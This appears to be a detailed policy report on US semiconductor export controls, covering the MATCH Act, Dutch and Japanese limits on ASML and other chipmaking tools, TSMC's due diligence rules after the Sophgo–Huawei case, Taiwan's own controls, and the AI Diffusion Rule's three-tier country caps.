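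China's SMIC makes Huawei's Ascend processors this way. Industry insiders cited by the Hindustan Times estimate that about 40% of the chips on each wafer work, compared with the usual 80%. At those rates, SMIC has to process two wafers to get as many working chips as a normal factory gets from one. If a layer also takes three DUV exposures instead of one EUV exposure, SMIC needs six times as many exposures for that layer to produce the same number of working chips.

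SMIC doesn't publish its yields, and they may improve with practice. The limit on how small the circuits can get looks firmer. David Dai of the broker Bernstein told the same outlet that Chinese chipmakers "are not able to shrink any more" with the tools they have.

### How Washington obtained the allied controls

In 2019 ASML was about to send its first EUV machine to China. American law usually covers a foreign product only if controlled American parts make up more than a quarter of its value, and this machine fell below the threshold. Mike Pompeo, then US secretary of state, therefore took the matter to the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, according to Amuse on X's *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, a newsletter article arguing against the act. American officials showed the Dutch an intelligence assessment, and the export licence lapsed. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China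 over MATCH Act* (2026) also describes heavy American pressure and a last-minute block. ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China, as Stanciuc's *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (2026) notes.

Chinese factories bought DUV machines instead. The American controls of October 2022 then put US toolmakers at a disadvantage, because a Chinese factory that could no longer buy from Applied Materials could try Tokyo Electron. The Biden administration spent the following months asking the Dutch and Japanese governments for matching rules, and in January 2023 the three governments reached an agreement that they never published. The Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, described the Dutch part to parliament that March, according to techyes. From September 2023 ASML needed a Dutch licence to export its more advanced immersion machines, the NXT:2000i and later models.

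Japan announced its own list in the same month as Schreinemacher's letter, and the list took effect in July 2023. It requires licences for 23 kinds of equipment, including tools for lithography, cleaning, deposition, etching and inspection. This range reflects how much of the production line Japanese companies supply. Exporters face lighter procedures for about 40 friendly destinations, which do not include China. The Japanese government said the list was not aimed at any particular country, and the Dutch rules don't name China either.

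Two older ASML models, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, were still outside the Dutch controls. In October 2023 BIS lowered its threshold for American parts to zero for these machines, so shipping one to an advanced Chinese factory required an American licence if it contained even one controlled American part. The rule did not apply if the Dutch government controlled the model itself. The Dutch government began controlling both models in September 2024 and took over the licensing from BIS.

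Amuse on X cites this episode as proof that the president already has the powers he needs. The article has a point, since the Netherlands adopted the controls without a new act of Congress. But the Dutch acted after Washington had claimed authority over the machines and offered to give up that authority if they adopted their own controls. The MATCH Act would make that method a general rule with a deadline.

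### The MATCH Act

Michael Baumgartner, a Republican, introduced the MATCH Act in the House in April 2026, and senators from both parties introduced a companion bill. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version on 22 April by 36 votes to 8, according to BillTrack50. The table compares the U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) with the text Baumgartner offered to the committee, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026).

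| | Senate bill | House substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Machines restricted throughout China | All immersion DUV machines, several kinds of etching and deposition tools, and equipment that already needs a licence | Equipment under listed codes, including DUV lithography, and tools already subject to a presumption of denial |
| Factories under tighter restrictions | Chinese-owned advanced factories; all plants of SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong, CXMT and YMTC; Chinese toolmakers | Advanced factories in China; plants of SMIC, CXMT and YMTC that US rules already restrict; Chinese toolmakers |
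| Servicing at those factories | Needs a licence, with a policy of refusal | Needs a licence |
| Deadline for allies | 150 days, plus up to 90 | 240 days, plus up to 60 |
| Expiry | None | After five years |

CXMT and YMTC make memory chips, and Hua Hong is a foundry. Both texts exempt existing factories in China that foreign companies own and run.

Officials could add other machines to the list if they were "chokepoints", meaning tools that China cannot make well enough or in sufficient quantity. Under the Senate bill, a tool would qualify if Chinese toolmakers could not meet 75% of demand from China and the other countries of concern, or if an advanced chipmaker outside those countries would prefer the market leader's version to the Chinese one.

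The restrictions on factories cover a much wider range of goods. They apply to any foreign product with any American content, and even to a product that contains a chip presumably made with American technology, as almost all modern machines do. Tom's Hardware points out, in *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*, that naming companies in the statute would also automatically cover their future subsidiaries, which the Commerce Department now has to assess one by one.

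Both bills define servicing to include repairs, calibration, software updates, training and remote advice. The Senate bill would tell officials to refuse licences for this work at the listed factories. The House substitute leaves out that instruction, although one of its reporting clauses implies that officials would judge servicing as strictly as sales.

The two texts also treat an ally's refusal differently. The House substitute requires American controls unless officials certify that every allied supplier has adopted matching rules. The Senate bill allows them only after officials certify that they have exhausted diplomacy with that country and that more delay would materially harm national security. Despite its shorter deadline, the Senate bill would give an administration more room to avoid a confrontation.

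If a country had not complied, the Commerce Department would have to either claim authority over its machines, through a version of the foreign direct product rule, or restrict the American parts inside them. The House text suggests DUV light sources as a possible target. ASML's subsidiary Cymer makes these in San Diego, so Washington could cut off the supply without claiming authority over the Netherlands. The department could lift its controls once the ally adopted equivalent ones, and would have to restore them within 60 days of finding that the ally had materially weakened its own.

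The agreement of 3 December that put the AI OVERWATCH Act into the annual defence bill also covered the MATCH Act. Eastland reports that negotiators changed the measures little but softened the one on servicing, so that companies would need American permission to maintain restricted machines instead of facing an outright ban. Reports differ on the deadline in the final text. The Hindustan Times gave it as eight months, as in the House version, while other outlets were still reporting the Senate's 150 days. If Trump signs the defence bill by the end of December, allies would have until about the end of May 2027 under the Senate's deadline or late August under the House's, before any extension.

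### The Dutch objection

The Dutch government doesn't dispute that China's access to advanced chip technology is a security problem, but it opposes American rules that reach beyond American borders. Trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma stated this in answer to written parliamentary questions about what the MATCH Act, an American bill, would mean for ASML (Hoogeveen and Sjoerdsma, 2026, *Aanhangsel van de Handelingen*). He said that each country is responsible for its own export laws, and he also raised a legal difficulty. The EU's regulation on goods with civilian and military uses requires Dutch export controls to be neutral between countries and officials to judge each application on its merits, whereas the MATCH Act's proposed controls would cover all of China, with a presumption of denial.

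That difficulty may be smaller than it looks, because any policy with "the same practical effect" would satisfy both American texts. The Netherlands has kept every EUV machine out of China since 2019 without a law that names China, and it could treat more DUV machines the same way. The Dutch objection to being ordered to do so is harder to resolve. A Dutch foreign ministry spokesperson called such measures "unacceptable between partners", according to Stanciuc, and Sjoerdsma has said that the United States "is not the boss of Veldhoven", the town where ASML is based.

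The EU's Blocking Statute, adopted in 1996 in response to American sanctions on Cuba, Iran and Libya, forbids European companies from obeying the foreign laws listed in its annex and lets them sue for damages those laws cause. It would cover the MATCH Act only if the European Commission added the act to that annex. Sjoerdsma (2026) told parliament in June that European law offers several ways to soften the effect of foreign rules, but declined to speculate about using any of them.

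The statute has a poor record. The EU updated it in 2018 to cover the sanctions that Trump had reimposed on Iran, but large European companies left Iran anyway because they had more to lose in the United States. ASML would be in an even weaker position because it needs American parts as well as American customers. Its light sources, for example, come from a factory in San Diego, and a European law that forbade ASML to follow an American order could not force that factory to keep supplying them.

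The Dutch have therefore put most of their effort into stopping the bill. Their foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, said in Beijing on 25 November that the government was focused on making sure it did not pass (Zhang, 2026, *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools*). The prime minister, Rob Jetten, promised a letter to Congress and planned to raise the matter with Trump at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, though Congress may have voted by then. The bill could also apply to the German companies Zeiss and Trumpf, which supply ASML, according to *Премьер Нидерландов раскритиковал MATCH Act США* (UA.News).

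European support for the Dutch has been cautious. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said allies should agree on export controls together, and France and Ireland backed the Dutch, according to UA.News' *EU backs Netherlands in ASML dispute with US*. But the French trade minister said the EU would not rush to take a position while Congress was still considering the bill. When European ministers complained to the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, he agreed to keep talking and stressed that the bill had come from Congress.

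### The sponsors' reply

Supporters of the MATCH Act answer that China can get around export rules because each country sets its own. The Vandenberg Coalition's *STATEMENT* argues that American toolmakers face restrictions that their Dutch and Japanese competitors do not, so the Dutch and Japanese companies can sell and service machines containing American technology where American firms cannot. Baumgartner adds that Chinese firms buy through front companies and third countries.

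Sponsors also argue that a Chinese company can buy a machine for an older factory, which the rules allow, and later move it to an advanced one. Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China's Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026) presents this as the reason for restricting whole companies as well as individual plants. Dutch-style case-by-case licensing is weak against such transfers, because officials can assess the factory on the application but have little control over where the machine goes years later.

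The weakness of the sponsors' case is that a countrywide ban would also affect chips for everyday products. China makes about two-thirds of the world's 28-nanometre chips, which go into cars and household electronics, and the factories that make them need DUV machines too. Those factories could not expand under a countrywide ban, according to the Hindustan Times, and supplies of older memory chips would tighten when memory is already scarce. A rule limited to advanced factories would avoid much of this disruption, but it would still let machines be used for advanced chipmaking by way of older factories.

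### Sales, stockpiles and substitutes

ASML's sales are the best evidence of how far existing controls have restrained Chinese buyers. Published figures for China's share of those sales differ because some count only machines and others include servicing.

| Year | Share of machine sales | Share of all sales |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | about 15% | – |
| 2023 | – | 26% |
| 2024 | 40% | 36% |
| 2025 | 33% | 29% |
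| January to September 2026 | – | 19% |

China's share rose steeply in the two years after the first American controls on chipmaking. Some of that growth came from ASML filling old Chinese orders while customers elsewhere delayed theirs. But Chinese buyers also had reason to hurry if they expected a ban, and the 2023 rules left many machines unrestricted. According to IO+, Chinese companies bought more than $13 billion of DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026. One estimate in the Hindustan Times puts the number in Chinese factories at 340 or more, over twice as many as at the end of 2023.

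These figures support the sponsors' claim that partial controls left a large gap. They also suggest that closing that gap now would have a delayed effect. CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). A ban on new sales starting in mid-2027 might not limit them until about 2030.

ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues that restrictions will push China to develop competing machines faster. Bernstein estimates that Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market grew from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026. Restrictions may not explain all of this growth, because it continued through 2024 even as ASML was selling more to China than ever. Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, expects Beijing to push ASML out of the market eventually whatever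 Washington does.

The share also varies widely by type of tool. Chinese companies have advanced furthest in etching, deposition and cleaning. In lithography, Tom's Hardware found no Chinese equivalent of ASML's immersion machines for volume production, and nobody has confirmed that a factory uses the most advanced Chinese model. A Chinese factory that loses access to Tokyo Electron may therefore switch permanently to a local supplier within a few years, while one that loses access to ASML has no alternative for now. Tokyo Electron also depends on China for a larger share of its revenue than ASML does, so the act could do more lasting commercial harm in Japan than in the Netherlands, even though the Dutch have protested more loudly.

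ASML's losses would depend mostly on servicing. IO+ estimates that ASML earns $1 billion to $1.5 billion a year from servicing in China, and that up to $9 billion of its total Chinese sales is at risk. Dassen has warned that a full servicing ban could cut ASML's revenue by 14% to 15%, far more than the service contracts are worth. He is probably assuming that customers would stop buying machines that nobody could maintain. In 2026 China also adopted decrees under which foreign companies can face heavy penalties if they break contracts to comply with another country's sanctions, and it has already retaliated against Dutch industry in the dispute over the chipmaker Nexperia.

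The limits on servicing could also affect Chinese AI chips sooner than the rest of the act. Without ASML's engineers, yields in Chinese factories would start to fall within 12 to 18 months, according to IO+. SMIC has little room for lower yields if only 40% of its advanced chips work now. A pseudonymous lithography specialist warned in the Hindustan Times that Chinese firms could hire ASML's local staff and take the machines apart to copy them. But the firms could already dismantle a few of their 340 machines, and copying the optics and light source well enough for mass production would be much harder than seeing how the parts fit together.

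The softened text would leave these decisions to the Bureau of Industry and Security. If the bureau refused most requests to service machines at SMIC, the act would have nearly the same effect as the original ban. If it granted them, SMIC could keep its present machines running, and the act would mainly limit how many more it could buy. The bureau reopened sales of the H200 to China in January 2026, so refusals are not certain.

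## Taiwan and South Korea: allies that make the advanced chips

Besides SMIC, Chinese chip designers can send their designs to TSMC in Taiwan or Samsung in South Korea, which own the extreme ultraviolet machines that SMIC cannot buy. The United States gets nearly all its AI chips from TSMC and much of its memory from South Korea, so it wants to keep these companies healthy while controlling whom they serve. American rules now affect which designs their foundries may accept and what equipment they may send to their own plants in China. Taiwan also has controls, some of which protect its lead over the United States as well as over China.

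### Taiwan's own limits

Taiwanese chipmakers need their government's approval for large investments abroad. Under the "N-2" rule, which officials described in late 2025, an overseas plant may use only technology at least two generations behind the newest in Taiwan. The previous policy required a gap of one generation. An April 2025 amendment to Taiwan's industrial law had already strengthened the government's power to refuse an investment on security grounds.

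TSMC began mass production of 2-nanometre chips in Taiwan at the end of 2025. The two previous generations were 5-nanometre and then 3-nanometre. TSMC's first factory in Arizona uses a variant of the 5-nanometre process, so it complies. The second is due to make 3-nanometre chips in 2027, and whether it complies depends on how officials classify A16, the process TSMC planned to introduce after 2-nanometre. If they count A16 as a new generation, the factory complies. If they treat it as a variant of 2-nanometre, the factory would have to wait for the A14 process, planned for 2028.

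Taiwan is stricter about China. TSMC's most advanced plant in China, in Nanjing, makes 16-nanometre chips, which TSMC first mass-produced in 2015. A 2022 law also allows up to 12 years in prison for passing designated core technologies to China or other foreign powers. These technologies include the processes for making 14-nanometre and smaller chips.

In June 2025 Taiwan added 601 organisations in China, Russia, Iran and elsewhere, including Huawei and SMIC, to its own export blacklist. Taiwanese companies now need a permit to send them controlled goods, though the blacklist helps only if the seller knows who the buyer is. The listing changed little for TSMC, which had stopped supplying Huawei in 2020 because of American rules. It mattered more for the smaller Taiwanese companies that sell materials and build clean rooms. Bloomberg had found some of them working on Huawei-linked chip plants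 in 2023.

### How TSMC's chips reached Huawei

In October 2024 the Canadian firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B, an AI processor, and found a die made by TSMC. The die matched one TSMC had been making for Sophgo, a Chinese designer linked to the bitcoin-equipment maker Bitmain. TSMC stopped shipments to Sophgo and informed the US government. Sophgo denied having any business with Huawei. Sophgo was not on the Entity List at the time, so checking its name against the list would not have stopped the order.

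Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, reported in March 2025 that TSMC had made more than two million of these dies. Huawei's later 910C processor uses two dies, so that would be enough for about a million processors before any losses in packaging, more than the 600,000 Huawei planned to make in 2026.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) warned foundries in October 2023 to be suspicious of any chip that combined more than 50 billion transistors with high-bandwidth memory. It later concluded that this relied too much on what customers told foundries. A chip can exceed the legal performance limits with fewer transistors. A customer could also keep a die just under the threshold and hire another company to package it into a more powerful product. Some contracts prevented foundries from studying a customer's design files, and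 even with the files it is hard to tell how fast the finished chip will be.

In November 2024 BIS ordered TSMC to stop making AI chips on its 7-nanometre and smaller processes for Chinese customers. Two months later it put Sophgo on the Entity List and issued a rule for all foundries.

### The foundry due diligence rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) shifted the burden of proof to foundries, which must now presume that any logic chip made on a 16-nanometre, 14-nanometre or smaller process is a restricted AI chip unless they can show otherwise. They need a licence to deliver any chip that this presumption covers. The bureau based the test on the process and the number of transistors because these are easier to verify than performance. The foundry knows which process it used, and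 the company that packages the chip can confirm how many transistors the package contains.

The January 2025 rule gave foundries three ways to overcome the presumption. In November 2026 BIS closed two of them to many designers.

| Evidence that a chip is not restricted | Who could use it from January 2025 | Who can use it since 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| An approved or authorised designer vouches for the chip | Designers that BIS has approved, or that meet its criteria | No change |
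| The foundry packages the chip and confirms that it has fewer than 30 billion transistors | Any designer, if the packaging takes place outside China and other D:5 countries | Closed to designers based in, or owned from, countries that need a licence for AI chips |
| An approved packaging company confirms the transistor count | Any designer | Closed to the same designers |

The count is an estimate:

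Transistor count = transistors per square millimetre × die area

The total includes every logic die in the package, so a designer cannot avoid the limit by splitting a processor into pieces. TSMC's 7-nanometre process fits about 91 million transistors into a square millimetre, so a chip reaches 30 billion at about 330 square millimetres. Nvidia's A100, made on the same generation of technology, measures 826 square millimetres. The 16-nanometre process fits only about 29 million transistors into a square millimetre. A single die would need more than 1,000 square millimetres to reach 30 billion, which is impossible because a lithography machine can expose at most 858 square millimetres at once. A package with several 16-nanometre dies can still reach the limit.

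BIS began with a list of 33 approved designers, including Nvidia, Apple and Taiwan's MediaTek and Realtek. It also approved 24 companies, six of them South Korean, to confirm transistor counts. Companies headquartered in China or another D:5 country cannot join either list, because BIS expects them to face pressure to give foundries false information.

Smaller designers in Taiwan and many partner countries can qualify as "authorised" instead. They must give the foundry information about themselves and their chips, which the foundry reports to BIS every quarter. The foundry also completes a questionnaire on warning signs, such as a customer who pays too much or names a freight company as the final destination. Authorised status was meant to be temporary for designers that did not seek full approval. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) moved the deadline for applications from April to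 31 December 2026. After that date, an applicant can count as authorised for 180 days.

The rule made it harder to repeat Sophgo's order, but Chinese designers could still have TSMC make a chip if the foundry or an approved packager confirmed that it had few enough transistors. A processor with 29 billion transistors can do useful AI work, and a data centre can install thousands of them.

### The November 2026 change and the paused shipments

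According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Chinese companies that could not buy the best AI chips had three other ways to get computing power: renting chips abroad, having them smuggled in, or designing their own and ordering them from a foreign foundry. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) mainly targets renting, but it also restricts orders from foundries.

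The rule removes the two tests based on transistor counts for designers in China, in the other countries that already needed a licence for AI chips, and in the five countries it added, such as Singapore. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that foundries must check a designer's location and its ultimate parent separately. A Chinese-owned designer in Germany can therefore no longer rely on these tests, and neither can a Singaporean start-up with no Chinese owners. The start-up can apply for approved status, but the Chinese-owned designer cannot and so depends on licences.

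According to 이 (2026), in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, Southeast Asia was included because Chinese investors could set up a front company there. The company could then split an AI processor into parts with few enough transistors to avoid the controls, and order them from a Korean or Taiwanese foundry. The January 2025 rule already counted all the dies in one package, but the count could be wrong if the company certifying it was unreliable.

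Another new provision requires a licence for restricted chips, whatever their destination, if their designer is neither approved nor authorised. Holland & Knight note that Israeli designers cannot qualify as authorised, so those without approved status face immediate disruption. Taiwanese designers can qualify, so this part of the rule treats Taiwan better than Israel, one of Washington's closest military partners.

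TSMC reacted within days, telling staff to halt affected orders on 16-nanometre and smaller processes until the customer had a US licence, according to two people cited in The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026). Chinese designers can generally still use the 28- and 40-nanometre processes, provided the chip has no high-bandwidth memory or advanced packaging. TSMC also began checking customers' shareholders, packaging companies and shipping routes more closely, including for orders placed through companies in Taiwan, Europe and the United States. Another person told Reuters, the newspaper's source, that some Chinese AI chip designers had been using TSMC's 7-nanometre process until the rule took effect, which would mean the earlier controls had left a gap.

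The pause also affected products that have little to do with AI data centres. TSMC makes smartphone processors for Xiaomi, Oppo and Vivo, and both TSMC and Samsung told consumer electronics customers that deliveries would stop while they applied for licences, according to Asianet Newsable's *TSMC, Samsung Reportedly Suspend Some Chip Deliveries To Chinese Customers*. Phone chips are affected because the foundry has to presume that a chip is fast enough to be restricted and that its designer meant it for data centres, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. Before November, a low transistor count was enough to clear a phone chip.

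TSMC also held shipments to designers outside China, including makers of car chips, according to Nikkei Asia reporting cited in Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*. Some of these delays should be short, since a designer in Taiwan or Europe can show that it is authorised. An industry insider cited by Asianet Newsable expected BIS to approve licences for phone chips too, but only after a process that could delay manufacturing.

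The broader rule is easier to enforce than one that kept the transistor test for phone chips and removed it only for chips sold to data centres. Under that narrower rule, BIS would have had to trust the designer's account of what a chip was for, and Sophgo's order had shown the danger of trusting a customer's account. But the broader rule makes Chinese phone companies and small Asian designers wait for decisions in Washington.

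### Allied factories inside China

The United States also has influence over the factories that Korean and Taiwanese companies run in China, because those factories use American machines and spare parts. Samsung makes NAND, the memory that keeps files when a device is off, in Xi'an. SK Hynix makes NAND in Dalian and DRAM, a computer's short-term memory, in Wuxi. TSMC has a plant in Nanjing.

The October 2022 controls could have stopped these plants from getting equipment. Washington first gave the companies temporary permission, then approved the Korean-owned plants in 2023 and TSMC's Nanjing plant in 2024 as validated end users, with no end date. A validated end user is a foreign facility that BIS has approved in advance, so suppliers do not need a licence for each shipment.

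BIS withdrew them in 2025, effective 31 December. The Commerce Department called the arrangement a "loophole" and said it would license what the plants needed to keep operating, but would not let them expand or upgrade (Liu, 2025, *How the US exerts controls over foreign chipmakers in China*). BIS expected about 1,000 extra licence applications a year. Chip factories constantly adjust and repair their machines, so a slow licensing decision on a single part could interrupt production.

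Days before the deadline, the United States settled on annual approvals. It allowed Samsung and SK Hynix to bring in equipment for 2026 and gave TSMC a similar licence for Nanjing. The companies no longer have to apply separately for each part, but they must reapply every year. Annual renewal lets Washington set new terms regularly and makes long-term investment in the plants risky.

Some of the companies have much more to lose than others. Samsung makes about 30% of its NAND in China. SK Hynix makes about 37% of its NAND and 35% of its DRAM there, according to Bernstein estimates cited by Liu. TSMC gets only about 2.4% of its revenue from Nanjing. Sanjeev Rana of the broker CLSA told Liu that the Korean companies' plants in China would become less competitive over time. He thought Washington ultimately wanted the companies to build memory factories in the United States. The plants in China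 were likely to fall behind anyway, because the newest DRAM requires EUV machines, which ASML has never shipped to China.

The threat to withhold approval is also less credible than it looks. The Korean plants in China produce about 15% of the world's NAND and 10% of its DRAM, and memory is scarce. If Washington shut them down, prices would rise for American buyers, and the Chinese memory makers YMTC and CXMT would gain customers. This may be why officials let the plants run but not upgrade. Congress has taken a similar view, since both versions of the MATCH Act exempt existing foreign-owned factories in China.

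### The US-Taiwan trade agreement

Washington has used tariffs to bring Taiwanese production to the United States and to get Taiwan to tighten its export controls. The two governments signed a memorandum in January 2026 and an Agreement on Reciprocal Trade in February. According to *The U.S.-Taiwan ART's Export Control Puzzle* (Yee, 2026), the United States agreed to lower its tariff on Taiwanese goods from 20% to 15%, and Taiwan agreed to reduce its own trade barriers. Taiwanese companies pledged to invest at least $250 billion in the United States, and Taiwan's government offered credit guarantees for another $250 billion.

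The memorandum also gives Taiwanese companies relief from American chip tariffs if they build factories in the United States. During construction, a company can import chips equal to two and a half times the factory's planned capacity without paying those tariffs. Once the factory is finished, the allowance falls to one and a half times its capacity. These terms may last longer than the 15% rate, because the US Supreme Court ruled later in February that the emergency law behind Trump's general tariffs did not authorise them, and the chip tariffs are based on a different law.

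The agreement also commits Taiwan to align its export controls with American ones. Yee asks what "alignment" requires. Part of the answer is that Taiwan plans to add AI servers and the most advanced chips to its list of controlled goods, as the economics minister, Kung Ming-hsin, told Bloomberg in October 2026. Sending them to China without permission would then be a crime under Taiwan's Foreign Trade Act. Kung linked the plan to commitments in the trade agreement but would not give a date, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan to curb AI chip exports to China*. Chuang (2026) reports in *Taiwan eyes US FDPR alignment to block AI transshipment* that the ministry also intends to align local rules with the American foreign direct product rule.

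At present, Taiwanese officials can warn a seller that a shipment to China may break American law, but prosecutors have to find another local offence to charge. BIS can fine TSMC, which needs American equipment and customers, but it has much less leverage over a small trading company in Taipei that resells a few servers. A Taiwanese criminal law would let local police and courts deal with such cases, and it is probably the most useful part of the agreement for enforcement.

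Aligning with American controls will be harder where they keep changing, as they have on the H200. If Taiwan writes the American thresholds into its own list, it will have to decide whether to copy each change, including those that loosen the controls.

### Moving production and the "silicon shield"

The United States has a defence treaty with South Korea but not with Taiwan. A 1979 law commits it to provide Taiwan with defensive weapons, but not to fight for the island. Many Taiwanese believe that their chip factories partly make up for that uncertainty, because the United States depends on them too much to let China destroy or capture them. They call this the "silicon shield", and some fear that the factories in Arizona will weaken it.

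American officials see the same dependence as a danger. A Chinese blockade or a severe earthquake could stop the supply of nearly all leading AI chips. Bloomberg Economics estimated in 2024 that a war over Taiwan would cost the world about $10 trillion, roughly a tenth of global output. Dependence could also make an American president more cautious in a crisis, since Beijing could threaten the chip supply without attacking. The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, has said he wants 40% of Taiwan's chip supply chain to move to the United States, but Taiwan's vice-premier, Cheng Li-chiun, called that impossible.

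TSMC now plans a smaller shift, and expects about 30% of its capacity for 2-nanometre and more advanced chips to be in Arizona once its factories there are complete. In an emergency, the United States would have that capacity in reserve but would still lose most of its supply. TSMC's main research centre would remain in Taiwan, and the N-2 rule would keep its newest processes there. TSMC has also had to send AI chips made in Arizona back to Taiwan for advanced packaging, so chip factories alone do not make the United States self-sufficient.

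The United States will probably remain so dependent on Taiwan for the rest of this decade that the new factories will remove little of whatever protection the chips provide. It is unclear how much they provide. American support for Taiwan predates TSMC's founding in 1987 and owes a great deal to the island's position between Japan and the Philippines, which would still matter if chip production moved to Arizona. But Trump has accused Taiwan of taking America's chip business and said it should pay for its defence, so chips may matter more to him than they did to earlier presidents. The N-2 rule gives Taiwan some insurance against losing his support if production moves, unless Washington makes scrapping the rule a condition of a future trade deal.

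### Cutting China off and the risk of war

Chinese companies have depended on TSMC too, and some analysts think this dependence makes China less likely to attack Taiwan. The technology writer Ben Thompson argued in 2025 that controls on China's access to TSMC's chips reduce what China would lose if the factories were destroyed. In his view, if AI becomes a major source of military power, China might gain from their destruction, because the United States would lose its supply of advanced chips while China would still have its own chipmaker, SMIC.

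An earlier proposal relied on the same dependence. In a 2021 article in the US Army War College's journal, Jared McKinney and Peter Harris suggested that Taiwan should credibly threaten to destroy TSMC's factories if China invaded. The threat would deter China only if China needs the factories, and each new restriction slightly reduces that need.

Supporters of the controls reply that chips from TSMC would also strengthen China's armed forces. Selling China more of them might therefore give Beijing a stronger economic reason to avoid a war while also improving its chances of winning one.

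The controls give China little reason to invade Taiwan in order to take its chip factories. A captured factory would soon stop working without foreign parts, software and engineers, as TSMC's then chairman, Mark Liu, pointed out in 2022. Critics sometimes compare the controls with the American oil embargo of 1941, after which Japan attacked Pearl Harbor and seized oilfields in Southeast Asia, but Japan could expect to pump oil from the wells it captured. Thompson's concern that China might destroy the factories is harder to answer, because China would need only missiles to do so.

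Nobody can measure how much weight Chinese leaders give to any of this. Beijing claimed Taiwan long before the island made advanced chips, and a decision to attack would depend mainly on politics and on whether Chinese commanders expected to win. Chips are more likely to affect the timing or the choice of targets. The argument from dependence also applies to more than AI processors. Until November 2026 the controls had left Chinese companies free to buy phone and car chips from TSMC, so a war would still have deprived them of a supplier they could not replace. If BIS grants licences for those chips quickly, China will keep most of that stake in TSMC's survival. If the pause lasts, China will lose it and American security will gain fairly little, because BIS never set out to deny China phone processors.

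## The AI Diffusion Rule: an attempt to sort every country into three groups

The United States developed its controls on China and its arrangements with the Netherlands, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea largely one country at a time. In January 2025, days before Joe Biden left office, his administration tried to set rules for every country. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, sorted countries into three groups and limited how much AI computing power most of them could import. It also created the first American export control on AI models. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but the Trump administration announced two days earlier that it would not enforce the rule, and repealed it in November 2026.

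### The three groups

The rule required a US licence to send advanced AI chips to any country, but exempted some buyers according to where they and their parent companies were based. The group names in this table are informal.

| Group | Members | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Partners | Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States | No licence needed if the buyer certified that it would follow certain conditions |
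| Middle | All other countries, about 150 | Licences available up to a national cap |
| Embargoed | Country Group D:5 and Macau | Presumption of denial, as before |

The Bureau of Industry and Security gave two criteria for partners. A partner's government had to have measures against the diversion of advanced technology, and the country needed an "ecosystem" in which companies would use advanced AI to further security and foreign policy interests shared with the United States. Officials could check the first criterion against a country's laws and enforcement record, but they had a great deal of discretion in judging the second.

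The partner exemption depended on where a company had its headquarters as well as where the chips would be located. A Polish company's data centre in Germany did not qualify, and a German company could not use the exemption to send chips to its own site in Poland.

### Switzerland, Israel, Poland, India and Singapore

BIS published no reasons for placing individual countries in their groups. It listed the partners and the embargoed countries, and every other country fell into the middle group without any finding against it. The United States already treated Switzerland, Israel, Poland, India and Singapore as partners for other purposes. All five belonged to Country Groups A:5 or A:6, whose members had been exempt from the earlier licence requirement for AI chips, so the rule left them worse off.

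Concern about chips being diverted probably explains why Singapore and India were placed in the middle group. Customers billed in Singapore accounted for nearly a fifth of Nvidia's revenue in the year to January 2025, although most of those chips went elsewhere. Bloomberg had reported in October 2024 that an Indian drug company was sending servers with Nvidia chips to Russia. Israel had a history of selling military technology to China, and had cancelled the sale of a radar aircraft in 2000 under American pressure.

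The exclusion of Poland and Switzerland from the partner group is harder to explain, since both belong to the main international agreements on export controls. Poland's small number of large AI data centres in 2025 doesn't by itself explain its exclusion, because New Zealand also had few and was a partner. Switzerland is neutral and has a free-trade agreement with China, but so is Ireland neutral, New Zealand has had a trade agreement with China since 2008, and both were partners. No single criterion accounts for the whole list of partners. Officials probably weighed how far they trusted each government and how much its companies mattered to the chip supply chain, then wrote criteria loose enough to fit their choices.

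### National caps and small orders

A buyer in the middle group could receive chips with a combined total processing performance (TPP) of up to 26.9 million a year without a licence. This exception covered only chips shipped directly from the seller to the buyer, not sales through distributors. The allowance would have met the needs of most universities and ordinary companies.

Larger orders needed a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security would presume approval until the chips it had licensed for a country reached 790 million TPP, the cap for the whole period from 2025 to 2027, and would then refuse further applications. An H100 has a TPP of 15,824, so the cap works out as follows:

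790,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 49,900 H100s

That is about half the number of H100s that Elon Musk's xAI installed in a single cluster in Memphis in 2024. The cap applied to total performance, so it allowed fewer of the faster chips, such as about 22,000 of Nvidia's B200s. Chips that broke or left the country no longer counted towards the cap.

Every country in the middle group had the same cap, so India, with 1.4 billion people, could import no more under it than Malta. A government could get its cap raised by up to 100% if it gave the United States assurances about protecting the chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 740* (2025) lists no countries under its heading for those that had given such assurances.

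### Approved data-centre operators

BIS set the caps low partly because it wanted large buyers to apply to become validated end users instead. A data-centre operator with this status could avoid separate licences. The rule created two classes of validated end user.

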